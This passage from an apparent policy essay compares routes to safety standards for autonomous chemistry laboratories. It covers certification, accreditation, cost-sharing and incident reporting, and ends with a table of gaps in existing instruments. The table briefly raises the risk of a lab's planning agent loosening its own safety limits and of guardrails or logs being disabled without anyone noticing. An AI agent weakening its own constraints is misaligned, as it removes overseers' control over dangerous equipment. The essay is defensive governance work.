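A separate US programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, required sites with listed chemicals above set quantities to have security plans. Its legal authority expired in July 2023, and the agency that ran it has since offered voluntary help. A 2019 EU regulation on explosives precursors, still in force, restricts sales to the public and requires businesses to report suspicious transactions and significant losses or thefts. Stock records could help a laboratory meet that reporting duty.

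*Safe-SDL* proposes turning such laws into limits that the safety kernel enforces. For instance, a fire code's cap on stored solvent would become a hard constraint on the inventory, and the system would block synthesis of controlled substances. This works well for rules based on a quantity or a list, but much less well for rules that depend on purpose, such as the treaty's ban.

### Three routes to a standard

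A government or professional body could set a standard for these laboratories by extending industrial safety certification, accrediting whole laboratories, or attaching conditions to funding and supplies. *Safe-SDL* suggests that the American Chemical Society and the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, among others, could develop consensus standards for their fields.

Certification works best for equipment. An assessor can test a safety controller, freeze its design and certify it for many laboratories. The method is mature, and suppliers understand it. But a controller's certificate doesn't cover customer checks, and it gives little information about who has the passwords after installation.

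Accreditation covers what people do with the equipment. An accreditor could examine access rights, overrides, refusals and logs every year. ISO 35001, a standard for managing biological risks in laboratories, is a partial model. ISO's *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations* (2026) helps laboratories apply the standard and adds no requirements. A chemical equivalent could list the guardrails that each kind of laboratory needs. The main danger is that accreditors end up checking paperwork while nobody tests physical guardrails such as door switches.

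Conditions on funding, insurance or supply can start sooner, because a funder or supplier can add a clause to its next contract. They also put pressure on the owner, who can get around every technical protection inside the building. But a privately funded laboratory has no grant to lose, and insurers have more reason to care about fires than about deliberate misuse, which policies often exclude. Suppliers might also each demand different evidence, adding paperwork without making the laboratory any safer.

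The best arrangement would probably combine certified safety controllers, accreditation for laboratories that can make highly toxic products, and funders and suppliers that ask for the accreditation instead of writing their own rules.

Cost is the most common objection to any such system. The ISO guidance document alone costs 227 Swiss francs, and assessment costs far more. Laboratories can greatly reduce the cost of assessment by sharing designs. If assessing a controller cost €200,000, a laboratory that designed its own would pay the full amount, while 200 laboratories that bought the same design would pay €1,000 each. The Machinery Regulation notes that about 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, and encourages notified bodies to reduce their fees accordingly.

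Small academic laboratories similarly complain that they have few staff and that paperwork takes students away from chemistry. The answer is to base the requirements on what a laboratory can make, as Smith and colleagues do in their security tiers. Laboratories should not be exempt just because they are small, since two people with one capable robot can make something very dangerous. A university could also provide one safety engineer and one log server for all its groups.

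The hardest objection to certification is that a laboratory may change its planning software every few weeks, while an assessment can take months, so certifying every version would be impractical. Assessors could instead certify only the parts that are separate from the planner and, as in an audit, repeat only the affected tests after a change. The Machinery Regulation already works partly in this way. Manufacturers have to include foreseen software updates in their risk assessment, and after a substantial modification nobody has to repeat tests on unaffected machines. This approach fails if the planner is also the laboratory's main guardrail, which is another reason not to design a laboratory that way.

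A standard should also improve in response to accidents. *Safe-SDL* recommends an international system for reporting incidents, similar to those in aviation and nuclear power. Reports would be anonymous and include only details relevant to safety. Such a system should accept reports of disabled guardrails even when nobody was hurt.

### Requirements that no instrument covers

Together, the existing instruments cover overheating, moving robots and intruders fairly well. None requires a product check that the owner cannot switch off, or a copy of the log outside the owner's control. None requires a complete self-driving laboratory to switch off each layer in turn and test whether the others still work. An accreditation standard for chemistry should start with these three requirements, because a laboratory could otherwise comply with every instrument in the table and still let one administrator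 disable its screening unnoticed.

| Requirement | IEC 61508, IEC 61511 and ISO 10218 | IEC 62443 | UL 4600 | Machinery Regulation | Weapons treaty and chemical rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable safety functions | Yes | No | Developer argues for its own targets | Yes, without fixed numbers | No |
| Settings protected from intruders | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Agent cannot loosen its own limits | Partly | Partly, through permissions | Partly | Yes, for physical hazards | No |
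| Record of changes to guardrails | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes, for safety software | No |
| Safe overrides for maintenance | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Evidence about a learning planner | No | No | Yes | Mainly if it performs a safety function | No |
| Refusal of forbidden products | No | No | No | No | They ban the product but require no automatic check |
| Product check the owner cannot switch off | No | No | No | No | No |
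| Copy of the log outside the owner's control | No | No | No | No | No |
| Trial removal of each layer in a complete laboratory | No | No | No | No | No |
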